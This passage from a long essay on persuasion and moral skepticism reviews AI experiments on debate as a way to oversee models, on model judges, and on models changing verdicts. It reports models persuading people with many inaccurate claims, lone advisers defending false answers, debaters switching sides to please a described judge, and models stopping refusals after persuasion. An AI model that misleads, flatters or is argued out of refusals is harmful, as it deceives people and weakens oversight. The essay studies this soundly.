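A later study suggests why listeners do so little to correct for this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and shifted people's opinions on political issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made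 about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Listeners seemed almost unable to tell when a speaker was making things up. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that the speaker had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

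These are correlations, and speakers who make many claims may differ in other ways. But if the number of claims matters this much, some opposing arguments written by a single model may be equally persuasive simply because the model can make as many claims for one side as for the other.

### Two speakers and a judge

In all these experiments, each conversation had one persuader. Greek courts and Roman audiences usually heard two, and the second could point out flaws in the first one's case. Researchers studying how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do have tried the same arrangement, with two models arguing for different answers and a less informed judge choosing between them.

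*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most hopeful result. It used questions about science fiction stories that the debating models could read and the judges could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers and could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers picked the right one 60 percent of the time, and those who also read a debate did so 88 percent of the time. With models as judges, debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

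Khan and colleagues also measured the truth advantage itself. They ran a tournament and gave each debater two ratings like those of chess players, one for its performance when it argued for correct answers and one for its performance when it argued for incorrect ones. In this system, a speaker with rating *A* beats a speaker with rating *B* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it has the correct answer, it should win about 64 percent of its debates against an equally skilled opponent who has the incorrect one. The debaters were stronger when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. So judges chose the correct answer more often when both debaters were more persuasive, roughly as Aristotle would have predicted.

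Making a lone adviser model more persuasive had the opposite effect. The model improved more at defending incorrect answers than correct ones, and the judges made more mistakes. Persuasive skill helped the judges only when an opponent of similar skill argued the other side.

There are two reasons not to treat this as a general law. First, the debaters' quotations were verified. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to discover it. Second, developers adjust these models using people's ratings of their answers, which Khan and colleagues note tends to make the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. If this training has given a model more practice at being truthful, then in a debate between two copies of it, the copy with the true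 side is the better advocate. Some of the advantage would then disappear with debaters who lie as well as they tell the truth.

### A debate without quotations

Carro and colleagues removed the quotations. They had two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and then gave up because they were not viable. Each debater spoke three times, in no more than 100 words.

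The debater with the false statement also had to keep to a wider false story, in this case that nobody had built an aircraft that could fly reliably at supersonic speed. In a debate about this pair, the debater with the true statement pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The reply follows well enough from its premise, but a reader who has heard of Concorde will know the premise is false.

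Before reading a debate, 41.3 percent of the 92 human judges chose the true statement, and afterward 57.6 percent did. This is well short of the 88 percent in the earlier experiment and only a little better than guessing. The reported percentages imply that 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. People who started wrong were therefore about three times as likely to switch. Random switching would also have raised accuracy, because the judges started below 50 percent, but it would have made both groups about equally likely to switch.

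By contrast, accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent when people talked with a single adviser instructed to defend one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Of the 41 people who started with the right answer, 18 switched to the wrong one, and of the 39 who started with the wrong answer, 16 switched to the right one.

If an adviser is equally persuasive on both sides and defends each equally often, its listeners will be right half the time on average, however persuasive it is. Suppose it wins over a share *p* of them whichever statement it defends. Then a share *p* are right when it defends the true statement and 1 − *p* when it defends the false one, which averages to one half. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people with one adviser were right 78 percent of the time, so the adviser must have been more convincing when it defended the true statement. The verified quotations probably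 explain much of the difference.

People with a single adviser also became more confident, with their average rising from 57.4 to 73.4 on a scale of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. Confidence rose less among people who read a debate, from 58.2 to 67.9. Sextus would have expected opposed arguments to leave at least some of these readers less sure of their answers. Everyone had to answer, but readers could have reported a confidence of zero.

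The evidence from human judges therefore supports the view that the true side has an advantage when two speakers oppose each other on a factual question, though the advantage was modest without quotations. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, which many judges already had strong opinions about. Human judges who used debates in that study chose correctly 70.1 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues report that debate improved human accuracy less there than in their study, although their own judges were less accurate to begin with.

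### When the judges are models too

People may not have time to judge every debate, so researchers would like weaker models to do it. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, a drop just small enough that it could have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

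Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks. Most of the models probably had the relevant facts in their training data already, so debaters could teach them little and had more chances to talk them out of a correct answer. The model judges in the science fiction experiment had not seen the stories, so they had more to learn from a debate.

Carro and colleagues also put model judges on panels of three or seven, which discussed each debate before giving their final answers. They had instructed some judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, they measured how often judges who were in the minority after reading the debate changed their answers. In panels of three, those who started with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, and those who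 started with the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. The judges who started with the true belief switched more often even though they had been more confident.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive than the right ones. That would reverse Aristotle's claim, but the evidence is weak. Judges on these panels tended to conform, whether the majority was right or wrong. In panels of three that did not have to reach agreement, 25.1 percent of judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion, compared with 8.2 percent of those in the majority. After the researchers adjusted for the judges' confidence, the difference could have been due to chance. They also suggest that a model may hold a belief assigned by its instructions more firmly if the belief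 is false than if it is true. The instructions also conflicted, because they asked the judges to stay in character but to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough.

The pattern also reversed when the panels combined different models. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority who had started with the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1 percent of the time, while those who had started with the false belief switched to it 27.8 percent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of copies became slightly less accurate. The judges on the mixed panels had different personas as well as different models, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

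## Whether models that argue better also judge better

Aristotle thought that practice in arguing both sides helps people see what is true. Developers of language models have a practical reason to hope he was right. Nobody has an answer key for moral dilemmas, but people can often tell a good argument from a bad one. If models that argued better also judged better, developers could improve their moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. Experiments so far offer little support for that hope.

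### Arguing against its own answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral and other contested questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a year before their debates about scientific statements. They began with 300 questions. Most were short moral scenarios, such as whether a doctor should pay for the supplies to perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurer won't cover. Fifty were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

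The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its stance. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving only 145.

A question is probably fairly easy if four models never change their answers to it. The remaining questions include whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have and whether a shopper should mock someone's height to amuse friends. Few speakers could argue both sides of these equally well.

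Every model debated every other model on all 145 questions. Each debater spoke three times, in about 200 words. In some debates the two wrote their speeches at the same time, and each model argued both sides. In others they took turns, so the second speaker could read the first's latest speech before replying. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged all the debates.

Carro and colleagues gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for defending its own stance and one for opposing it. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own stance. The best debater overall was o3, but when the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3 when each defended its own stance. The main difference was that o3's performance dropped less when it argued against its own stance. None of the models argued both sides with the equal success that Seneca associated with Protagoras.

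The researchers think this supports an assumption behind using debate to supervise AI systems, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They count a model as lying when it argues against its own stance, even if that stance is wrong.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already leaned toward the same side as the debaters. For each question, the researchers measured how often the judge reached whichever verdict it gave more often. The average was 85.9 percent when the debaters took turns, 84.5 percent when they wrote simultaneously, and 77.7 percent when a single adviser argued for one side and answered the judge's questions. A judge who tossed a coin would have averaged about 61, 58 and 64 percent respectively, because one side usually comes up more often in a short run of tosses. So on many questions, the judge usually favored one side, whoever defended it.

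Models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, so they may well share moral leanings. If the judge usually favored the side the debaters had chosen when questioned alone, the debaters would win more often on that side even if they argued both sides equally well. This would happen even if the view they shared with the judge were mistaken. To test whether this happened, the researchers would need to measure the judge's stance before the debates, which they suggest for future work.

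### Better arguments that lost

Carro and colleagues also had a different model, GPT-5-chat, rate pairs of arguments that one debater had written on the same question, one defending the debater's own stance and one opposing it. GPT-5-chat rated the opposing arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Yet the debaters won less often when they argued against their own stance.

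Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer and more elaborate stories, which may seem better made, but they are not sure that this applies to AI systems. Alternatively, a speaker may have to work harder to defend an unpopular conclusion. Arguing that a trainer should be honest about their certifications takes a sentence or two, because almost everyone already agrees, while arguing that the trainer should lie requires describing clients who would benefit, rules that make no sense, and perhaps a rival who lies too. A reader could admire the argument for lying and still vote for honesty.

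The two results also come from different models doing different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided who was right, while GPT-5-chat compared single arguments taken out of their debates. The results may conflict partly because the two models disagree. Still, the conflict resembles Ikeda's finding that students' ratings of arguments about the trolley problem did not predict which ones would change people's minds.

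### The advantage of speaking second

When the models took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of each pair's 290 debates in five of the six pairs. An unbiased judge would have given it about half. The second speaker could answer the speech the judge had just read, and nobody could answer its last one. Cicero gave Laelius the same advantage in his debate about justice.

Some of this advantage may come from how the researchers assigned the sides. Before each debate, they described the judge to the first speaker and let it choose which side to defend. They had written the description to conflict with the model's own stance. For example, one model had put duty above retribution, so the researchers described the judge as a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description. The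 second speaker had to defend the other side.

But the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not vindictive. The researchers had told it to be objective. A first speaker that switched sides to please an imaginary judge therefore gave its opponent the side that the first speaker had favored, and the real judge may have favored that side too. Letting the other model speak first in the next debate would not solve this, because that model could also switch sides.

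The lack of human judges is a serious limitation, especially on moral questions, where a judge's earlier views matter a lot. The measure of belief is also crude, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. They told the models to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words and not to be neutral, so a model could hardly answer that a question was evenly balanced. A model may also give the same answer after rewording only because it has a fixed way of responding to questions of that kind. Since nobody knows the correct answers, the experiment can't show whether debating improved the judge's verdicts.

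### Rewarding a model for good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports a more direct test, in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to write arguments that it rated highly itself. The training had six steps:

1. A larger model read passages from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It extracted 185 dilemmas in which two duties conflict and translated each into logical notation.
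2. A logic program checked that a person in the situation could fulfill either duty but not both. This ruled out dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156.
3. The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, making 780 tasks. The frameworks were Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do), care ethics (which stresses what people owe to those who depend on them) and social contract theory (which asks what rules people could agree on).
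4. For each task, the small model wrote eight arguments, all based on the assigned framework.
5. The same model compared the eight arguments in pairs and chose the better one in each. Eight arguments make 28 pairs, and it judged every pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie.
6. A program turned these choices into a score for each argument. It then adjusted the model to make arguments that scored above the average of the other seven more likely, and low-scoring ones less likely.

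The scores come from a formula for the probability that one argument beats another. If the strengths of two arguments are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first wins with probability

e^*s*₁ ÷ (e^*s*₁ + *ν* × e^*s*₂),

where *ν* is a number greater than 1 that leaves room for ties. For example, if *ν* were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40 percent of the time and tie the other 20 percent. The program finds the strengths that best fit the model's choices, and then takes something off for arguments that are longer than the rest of their group.

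The method depends on the model being a reasonable judge of arguments, so before training, the researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. In about a third of the pairs, the model declared a tie or changed its choice when the order changed. In the rest, it agreed with people's preference 78.5 percent of the time. It did little better than chance when people had a slight preference, and agreed with them 93.3 percent of the time when they had a strong one.

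But the eight competing arguments always came from the same framework. The training never compared a utilitarian argument with a Kantian one about the same dilemma, and it didn't reward the model for choosing the better verdict. The exercise was therefore closer to a Sophist's training in advocacy than to what Aristotle recommended.

The researchers then tested the model on material that it had not trained on. The table compares its results before and after training.

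| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever person in a conflict told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's description of the problem without question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
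| Reached no stable choice between two arguments written by people | 33.5% | 47.3% |

Training made the model more decisive. Its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, and its advice was more direct. Under every framework, it used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less often. The researchers describe this as a shift from weighing considerations to issuing verdicts.

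The model's judgment did not improve along with its confidence. The test of siding with the narrator used posts asking for advice about a personal conflict, along with versions that told the same story from the other person's side. A model fails if it sides with the narrator in both versions. In the grain merchant's case, a failing model would tell the merchant that he had done nothing wrong and tell a Rhodian that the merchant had treated him badly. The model failed almost as often after training as before. On the fables it did slightly worse after training, and the drop was too large to be explained by chance variation among the fables.

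The last row of the table shows that the model judged other people's arguments less consistently after training to write arguments that it rated highly. It made fewer stable choices between two arguments, though those choices agreed with human raters about as often as before. The training also made the model firmer about dilemmas.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to do so in the easiest way, by accepting whatever premises the user supplies. They also made the untrained model's verdicts more consistent by putting four well-chosen examples in its instructions. Only 2.1 percent of its verdicts then depended on the order of the options, and it sided with the narrator much less often. But it accepted the user's description of the problem in 29 percent of cases, and it called 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 before.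 The examples improved some kinds of judgment and worsened others, so no single test would have shown whether the model judged better overall.

It isn't certain that the trained model argued better. No person rated its arguments, so the only evidence is that the training followed the model's own preferences. The figures for indirect advice and unquestioned premises also come from the model rating its own replies. A larger model's ratings showed the same trends, with indirect advice becoming rarer and acceptance of the user's premises more common, but they put that acceptance at more than half of cases both before and after training. The fables are a limited test too, because each has one approved moral, and picking it out is a different skill from settling a conflict between duties.

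The researchers trained only one size of model, and each version only once. But they repeated the experiment with dilemmas that a model had invented instead of ones from novels, and again with the training also applied to the model's private reasoning. In both cases, the verdicts became about as consistent as in the original experiment, and the model sided with the narrator slightly more often.

### Changing a verdict after an argument

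A good judge should also change a verdict when given a good reason and keep it when given a bad one. Researchers have measured how often models change their moral verdicts, but not whether those changes were justified.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, models had to choose between two statements about a dilemma. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform with loudspeakers and projections in a public square, but a backlog has delayed their permits, and the neighbors have complained about noise. The researchers picked cases on which models from different companies gave opposite answers. Two models that disagreed then debated for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. Afterward, the researchers asked the same question again.

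GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7 percent of cases after a debate. It did so in 72.7 percent after another model had tried to persuade it with facts and research. The other persuasive methods, such as appeals to empathy or to the opinions of admired people, changed its answer in 61 to 66 percent of cases. The other models changed less:

| Model | Changed its answer after a debate | Changed its answer after persuasion with facts |
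|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% |

These percentages reflect more than changes in moral views. Half of the cases were moral dilemmas, and the other half were questionable requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. In the second group, a change could mean that a model had stopped refusing. Choosing cases on which models disagreed may also have raised the figures, since models' answers may be less stable on such cases. Still, GPT-5 was probably not answering at random. In a separate part of the study, which used different questions, it changed only 1.7 percent of its answers on political issues after doing its own research on the web.

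In the debates, GPT-5 made its own case for ten rounds and read the opposing one. Afterward, it had to choose one of the two statements, with no option to say it was undecided, and it chose the opposing statement more often than not. The researchers also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, with a compromise at 50. After a debate, GPT-5's ratings had moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side, which would bring a rating of 80 close to the middle. But the same average could come from some ratings moving all the way across and others not moving at all.

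The researchers also gave models a role in the situation, such as the city official handling the artists' request, and asked what they would do. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its decision in 40.6 percent of cases, less often than it changed its stated view. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision in 40 percent, much more often than it changed its stated view. So a model may act differently after an argument even if it still endorses the same statement.

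Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose the disputes that had divided the forum's users most. Each model gave a verdict and an explanation, read the other's, and answered again, until the two agreed or had gone four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change theirs just to reach agreement.

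GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it did so in 0.6 percent of the 1,000 disputes, while Gemini did so in 41.2 percent. The two had disagreed at the start in 46.4 percent of the disputes, so Gemini changed its verdict in almost nine out of ten disagreements. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1 percent of disputes, and Claude changed its verdict in 28.2 percent.

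GPT-4.1 might have had better reasons, but it behaved very differently when the models took turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in 66.1 percent of disputes when they answered independently. When Claude gave its verdict first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90 percent. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40 percent, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict and explanation apparently made Claude less likely to reach the same conclusion.

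Sachdeva and van Nuenen statistically separated a model's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict from its tendency to copy a verdict that another model had just given. Both tendencies were strongest in GPT-4.1. Its odds of choosing a verdict were about eight times higher if it had already given that verdict itself, and about nine times higher if another model had already given it in the same round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no tendency to copy a verdict from the same round.

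Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and they warn that newer models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. But the differences they found are large enough to take seriously. If GPT-4.1 had responded only to the quality of Claude's reasons, it should have mattered little whether it read them before or after giving its own first verdict.

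## What balanced arguments do and do not justify

A model may change its moral verdict because another model gave it a good reason, or because of something irrelevant, such as which model spoke first. People who hear strong speeches on both sides have similar reason to question their own reactions. How much a listener can learn from two balanced arguments depends on who argued, who listened, whether the same person heard both sides, and whether anything besides the speeches could settle the question.

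| Case | Who argued | To whom | Did one listener get both sides? | Could anything else settle the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protagoras's debates | Sophists and their pupils | Greek audiences | Probably, but no pair survives | It depends on the question |
| Antiphon's First Tetralogy | One writer, as prosecutor and defendant | An imaginary jury | Yes | In a real trial, witnesses might |
| *Dissoi Logoi* | One anonymous author | Pupils or readers | Yes | Often a missing qualification does |
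| Carneades in Rome | One speaker, on successive days | Romans | Reportedly | No |
| Sextus Empiricus | A skeptic opposing whatever he heard | Himself or a dogmatist | Yes | Nothing he had found |
| Trolley experiments | A language model | Separate groups of people | No | No |
| Conspiracy experiments | A language model | Separate groups of people | Only if they had a correcting conversation | Yes, mostly |
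| Debates about facts | Two copies of a model | A judge | Yes | Yes |
| Moral debates between models | Two different models | A third model | Yes | No |

In the debates about facts, a judge heard both sides of a question with a known answer. No experiment has done this for a moral question, so nobody has measured whether hearing both sides brings people closer to the right moral answer.

Most of the ancient pairs also had a single author. Antiphon could keep strengthening either speech until the two matched, so their balance is mainly a sign of his skill. In a real trial, each side has its own witnesses and a strong motive to find whatever helps it. Equally good cases from two equally able and well-prepared opponents are therefore better evidence that the facts are divided. A language model that writes both speeches on request can adjust them as Antiphon could, so their balance is also weaker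 evidence than balance between real opponents.

### From balance to suspension

Someone who thinks that balanced arguments call for suspending judgment could reason as follows:

1. A listener finds the arguments for and against a moral claim equally persuasive.
2. Arguments that a listener finds equally persuasive give equally strong reasons.
3. The listener has no other reasons for or against the claim.
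4. People whose reasons for and against a claim are equally strong ought to suspend judgment about it.
5. Therefore the listener ought to suspend judgment about the claim.

Sextus might not have asserted this, since he often seems only to report how balanced arguments affected him. But anyone who recommends suspending judgment to others needs an argument like this. The argument is valid, so a listener can resist the conclusion only by rejecting a premise.

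Few actual listeners may find two opposed arguments equally persuasive, as Stanley's study of political issues suggested.

The premise that people ought to suspend judgment when their reasons balance is hard to deny but easy to misapply. Dunphy (2023), in *Sextus and the Nature of Suspension*, argues that for Sextus, suspending judgment includes believing that one can't yet tell whether a claim is true because the cases for and against it appear equally strong. He relies on Sextus's explanation that the skeptics said "no more" to mean that they didn't know which of two things to assent to. Such a belief can be mistaken, because a listener who can't tell from the two speeches alone whether the merchant did wrong may still be able to tell from something else she knows.

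Suspending judgment also doesn't determine what to do. A merchant who thinks there is an even chance that his silence would wrong the Rhodians can compare the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary warning would cost him some profit, while wrongful silence might leave families in debt. He could reasonably speak up without having decided which speech was better.

The argument therefore depends mainly on whether equally persuasive speeches give equally strong reasons, and on whether the listener has any reasons beyond those in the speeches.

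### What a persuasive speech is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. To use it, a listener states her confidence as odds and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a machine produces a persuasive speech for any claim with probability 0.9, whether the claim is true or false. A persuasive speech from it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.9, which is 1. A woman who is 95 percent confident that the merchant should have warned the Rhodians has odds of 19 to 1. If the machine gives her a persuasive speech for either side, her odds should stay at 19 to 1.

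A second listener started at 50 percent, heard one of these speeches and rose to 80 percent. His odds went from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, as if the machine were four times as likely to produce the speech for a true claim as for a false one. Since the machine is equally likely to produce it either way, he should go back to 50 percent. He doesn't need to hear the opposing speech, only to know that the machine could have written one.

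If the woman had reacted as strongly to a speech against her view, she would have fallen from 95 to about 83 percent. Once she learned how the machine worked, she should have returned to 95. Balance therefore removes only the confidence that came from how persuasive the arguments were, and it gives the woman and the man no reason to move their views closer together.

Much the same holds if Aristotle was right that truth has an advantage. Suppose the machine writes one speech for a claim and one against it. It succeeds with probability 0.9 when it argues for the true side and 0.6 when it argues for the false side, and on any given question, success on one side doesn't affect its chances on the other.

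| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both speeches persuade | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Only the speech for it persuades | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 | 86% | 99% |
| Only the speech against it persuades | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1/6 | 14% | 76% |
| Neither persuades | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 50% | 95% |

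A listener has good reason to hear both sides, because she learns a lot if one speech fails to persuade her. If both persuade her, she learns nothing, and her confidence stays where it was before.

A machine can also write many drafts and show only the best one, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose a single draft persuades with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of 2. With ten independent drafts, the chance that at least one persuades is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99 percent, if the claim is true and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2 percent, if it is false, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.03. Ikeda chose his trolley arguments in a similar way, by having students rate a set of candidates.

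### Why checking the premises changes the sum

So far the listener's only evidence has been that a speech persuaded her. Examining the speech gives her more. Suppose that careful checking finds no fault in 80 percent of persuasive cases for true claims and in 20 percent of persuasive cases for false ones. Surviving the check then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the speech's claim. The man who went from 50 to 80 percent on first hearing would be justified in his 80 percent if the speech survived. The woman at 95 percent should fall to 83 percent if the speech against her view survives. If she finds a fault in it, she should rise to about 99 percent, because persuasive speeches for false claims fail the check more often.

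Checking can also show that a listener's beliefs are inconsistent, as when the listener accepts every premise of both valid arguments about the merchant. One rests on the rule that selling without lies or force never wrongs the buyer, and the other on the rule that profiting by hiding something buyers badly need to know always does. Each adds a premise about the facts of the sale.

Suppose a listener thinks each of the four premises is 90 percent likely to be true. Each premise then has a 10 percent chance of being false, so the two premises of the first argument are at least 80 percent likely to both be true. She must therefore be at least 80 percent confident that the merchant did no wrong. For the same reason, she must be at least 80 percent confident that he did wrong. These conclusions contradict each other, so her confidence in the two can't add up to more than 100 percent, and she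 has to lower her confidence in some premise.

Both speakers accept the facts about the sale, so she should look at the general rules. If she is certain of the facts, the probabilities of the two rules can't total more than 100 percent, however attractive each sounds alone. She can choose between them by testing each on other cases. The first rule would also excuse someone who let a buyer sit on a snake, and few people will accept that.

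Like Carneades' tests, this check is weaker in ethics than in matters of fact, and a false rule could easily pass it. Suppose that 60 percent of true moral rules and 40 percent of false ones pass. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so a pass would raise someone's confidence in a rule from 50 to 60 percent.

Checking each statement separately is also not enough. In the conspiracy experiments, a model misled people mostly with accurate claims. The listener needs to know what the speaker left out. An opponent is well placed to tell her, so a second speech can be useful even though its persuasiveness is not evidence.

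### Where the rest of the confidence comes from

A skeptic will ask where the woman's 95 percent confidence came from. She probably didn't reach it by reasoning. Hiding the news from hungry people seemed wrong to her, as it would have to her parents and most people she knows.

The skeptic can apply the same calculation to these sources. Parents usually teach what their own parents taught them. If she had a 90 percent chance of growing up with this conviction whether it was true or false, her upbringing has a likelihood ratio of 1, as the machine's speeches do.

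She may reply that her upbringing is reliable on such matters. The skeptic can then turn to Sextus's five modes, which scholars ascribe to the ancient skeptic Agrippa. According to Dunphy, Sextus says the modes apply to every object of inquiry.

He can say that other parents taught their children that a clever silence is good business. If she answers that her moral sense has usually led her right, she can only have checked it by using the same moral sense. If she appeals to a further standard, that standard will need support too, and if she refuses to go on, she is relying on a bare assumption.

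This is a serious challenge, but it does not establish that she should be 50 percent confident. If every source of her confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, she should return to the confidence she had before she had any evidence, and nobody can tell her what that was. It would be 50 percent if she divided the possibilities into "silence is wrong" and "silence is not wrong," but it might be a third if she divided them into wrong, merely permissible and required. A skeptic who insists on either starting point is also making an unsupported assumption. Sextus would probably not insist on one, because suspending judgment in his sense is different from being 50 percent sure.

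The modes also apply to much more than ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no ancient skeptical school confined its skepticism to values. Someone who uses the modes against moral beliefs while trusting their beliefs about ships and harvests has to explain the difference. They could say that people usually find out when they are wrong about a ship but may not when they are wrong about justice. That is a good reason to be less confident about justice, but it depends on how often people correct their moral errors, which the modes don't establish.

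### Convictions firmer than the arguments against them

Some convictions seem more certain than any premise a skeptic could use against them. Philosophers associate this reply with G. E. Moore, an English philosopher of the early twentieth century, who thought he was more certain that he had hands than that a skeptic's premises were true. Fantl (2020), in *Knowing Our Limits*, a review of a book of that name by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, explains it with a trick proof that 2 = 1. One familiar version of the proof has these steps:

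1. Let *a* = *b*.
2. Multiply both sides by *a*, so that *a*² = *ab*.
3. Subtract *b*² from both sides, so that *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
4. Factor both sides, so that (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
5. Divide both sides by (*a* − *b*), so that *a* + *b* = *b*.
6. Since *a* = *b*, it follows that 2*b* = *b*, and so 2 = 1.

The fifth step divides by zero. But someone who can't find the mistake should still conclude that there is one, because they have much better reason to believe that 2 and 1 are different numbers than to trust every step. Fantl distinguishes answering an objection by finding its error from answering it by appealing to one's total evidence. He thinks Ballantyne, who wants people to be less confident about controversial questions, pays too little attention to the second kind of answer.

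The same can happen in ethics. Suppose a clever speaker presents a valid argument, with three plausible premises, that the merchant may poison the Rhodians. A listener who is 99.9 percent sure that this would be wrong must put the chance that all three premises are true at no more than 0.1 percent. At least one premise must then be no more than about two-thirds likely, even if all three sounded nearly certain. She can reject the conclusion without knowing which premise to reject.

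But the *Dissoi Logoi* assumes its audience will agree that selling the people of a captured city into slavery is just. A Greek who was 99.9 percent sure of this could have used the same calculation to dismiss every argument against slavery. The firmness of a conviction describes the person who holds it, much as the persuasiveness of a speech describes its effect on listeners. If false convictions are often as firm as true ones, firmness is no more evidence of truth than persuasiveness is.

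This counter-reply is sound against convictions supported only by their firmness, but Fantl's reply concerns total evidence, which can include much more. A conviction that people keep after hearing from those it harms has passed a test that some false convictions would fail. Nobody knows what share of false convictions would fail it, so the test can't provide a precise likelihood ratio. The Greek slave owner's conviction had not been tested this way. He had probably never heard a serious speech on behalf of the people he bought, and he had an obvious interest in not hearing one.

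Ballantyne accepts that total evidence can defeat some objections, such as those of people who think the earth is flat. According to Fantl, Ballantyne doubts that it does so in most of the disagreements people care about. Fantl is more optimistic. He thinks total evidence might protect the belief that sexual orientation is morally neutral, for example, and says that this has to be decided case by case. That seems right, and the judgment against the merchant is less secure than the judgment against the poisoner. Some thoughtful people have defended the merchant, and a person who is 95 percent sure he did wrong has less room to dismiss their premises than a person who is 99.9 percent sure about the poisoner.

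### Holding a view without being dogmatic

A person who stays at 95 percent after hearing a brilliant case for the other side may look dogmatic. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, discussed a paradox about such people in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, according to Borges, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. It can be set out in four steps:

1. If someone knows that a claim is true, they know that any evidence against it is evidence against something true, and so is misleading.
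2. People may disregard evidence that they know is misleading.
3. So anyone who knows a claim may disregard all future evidence against it.
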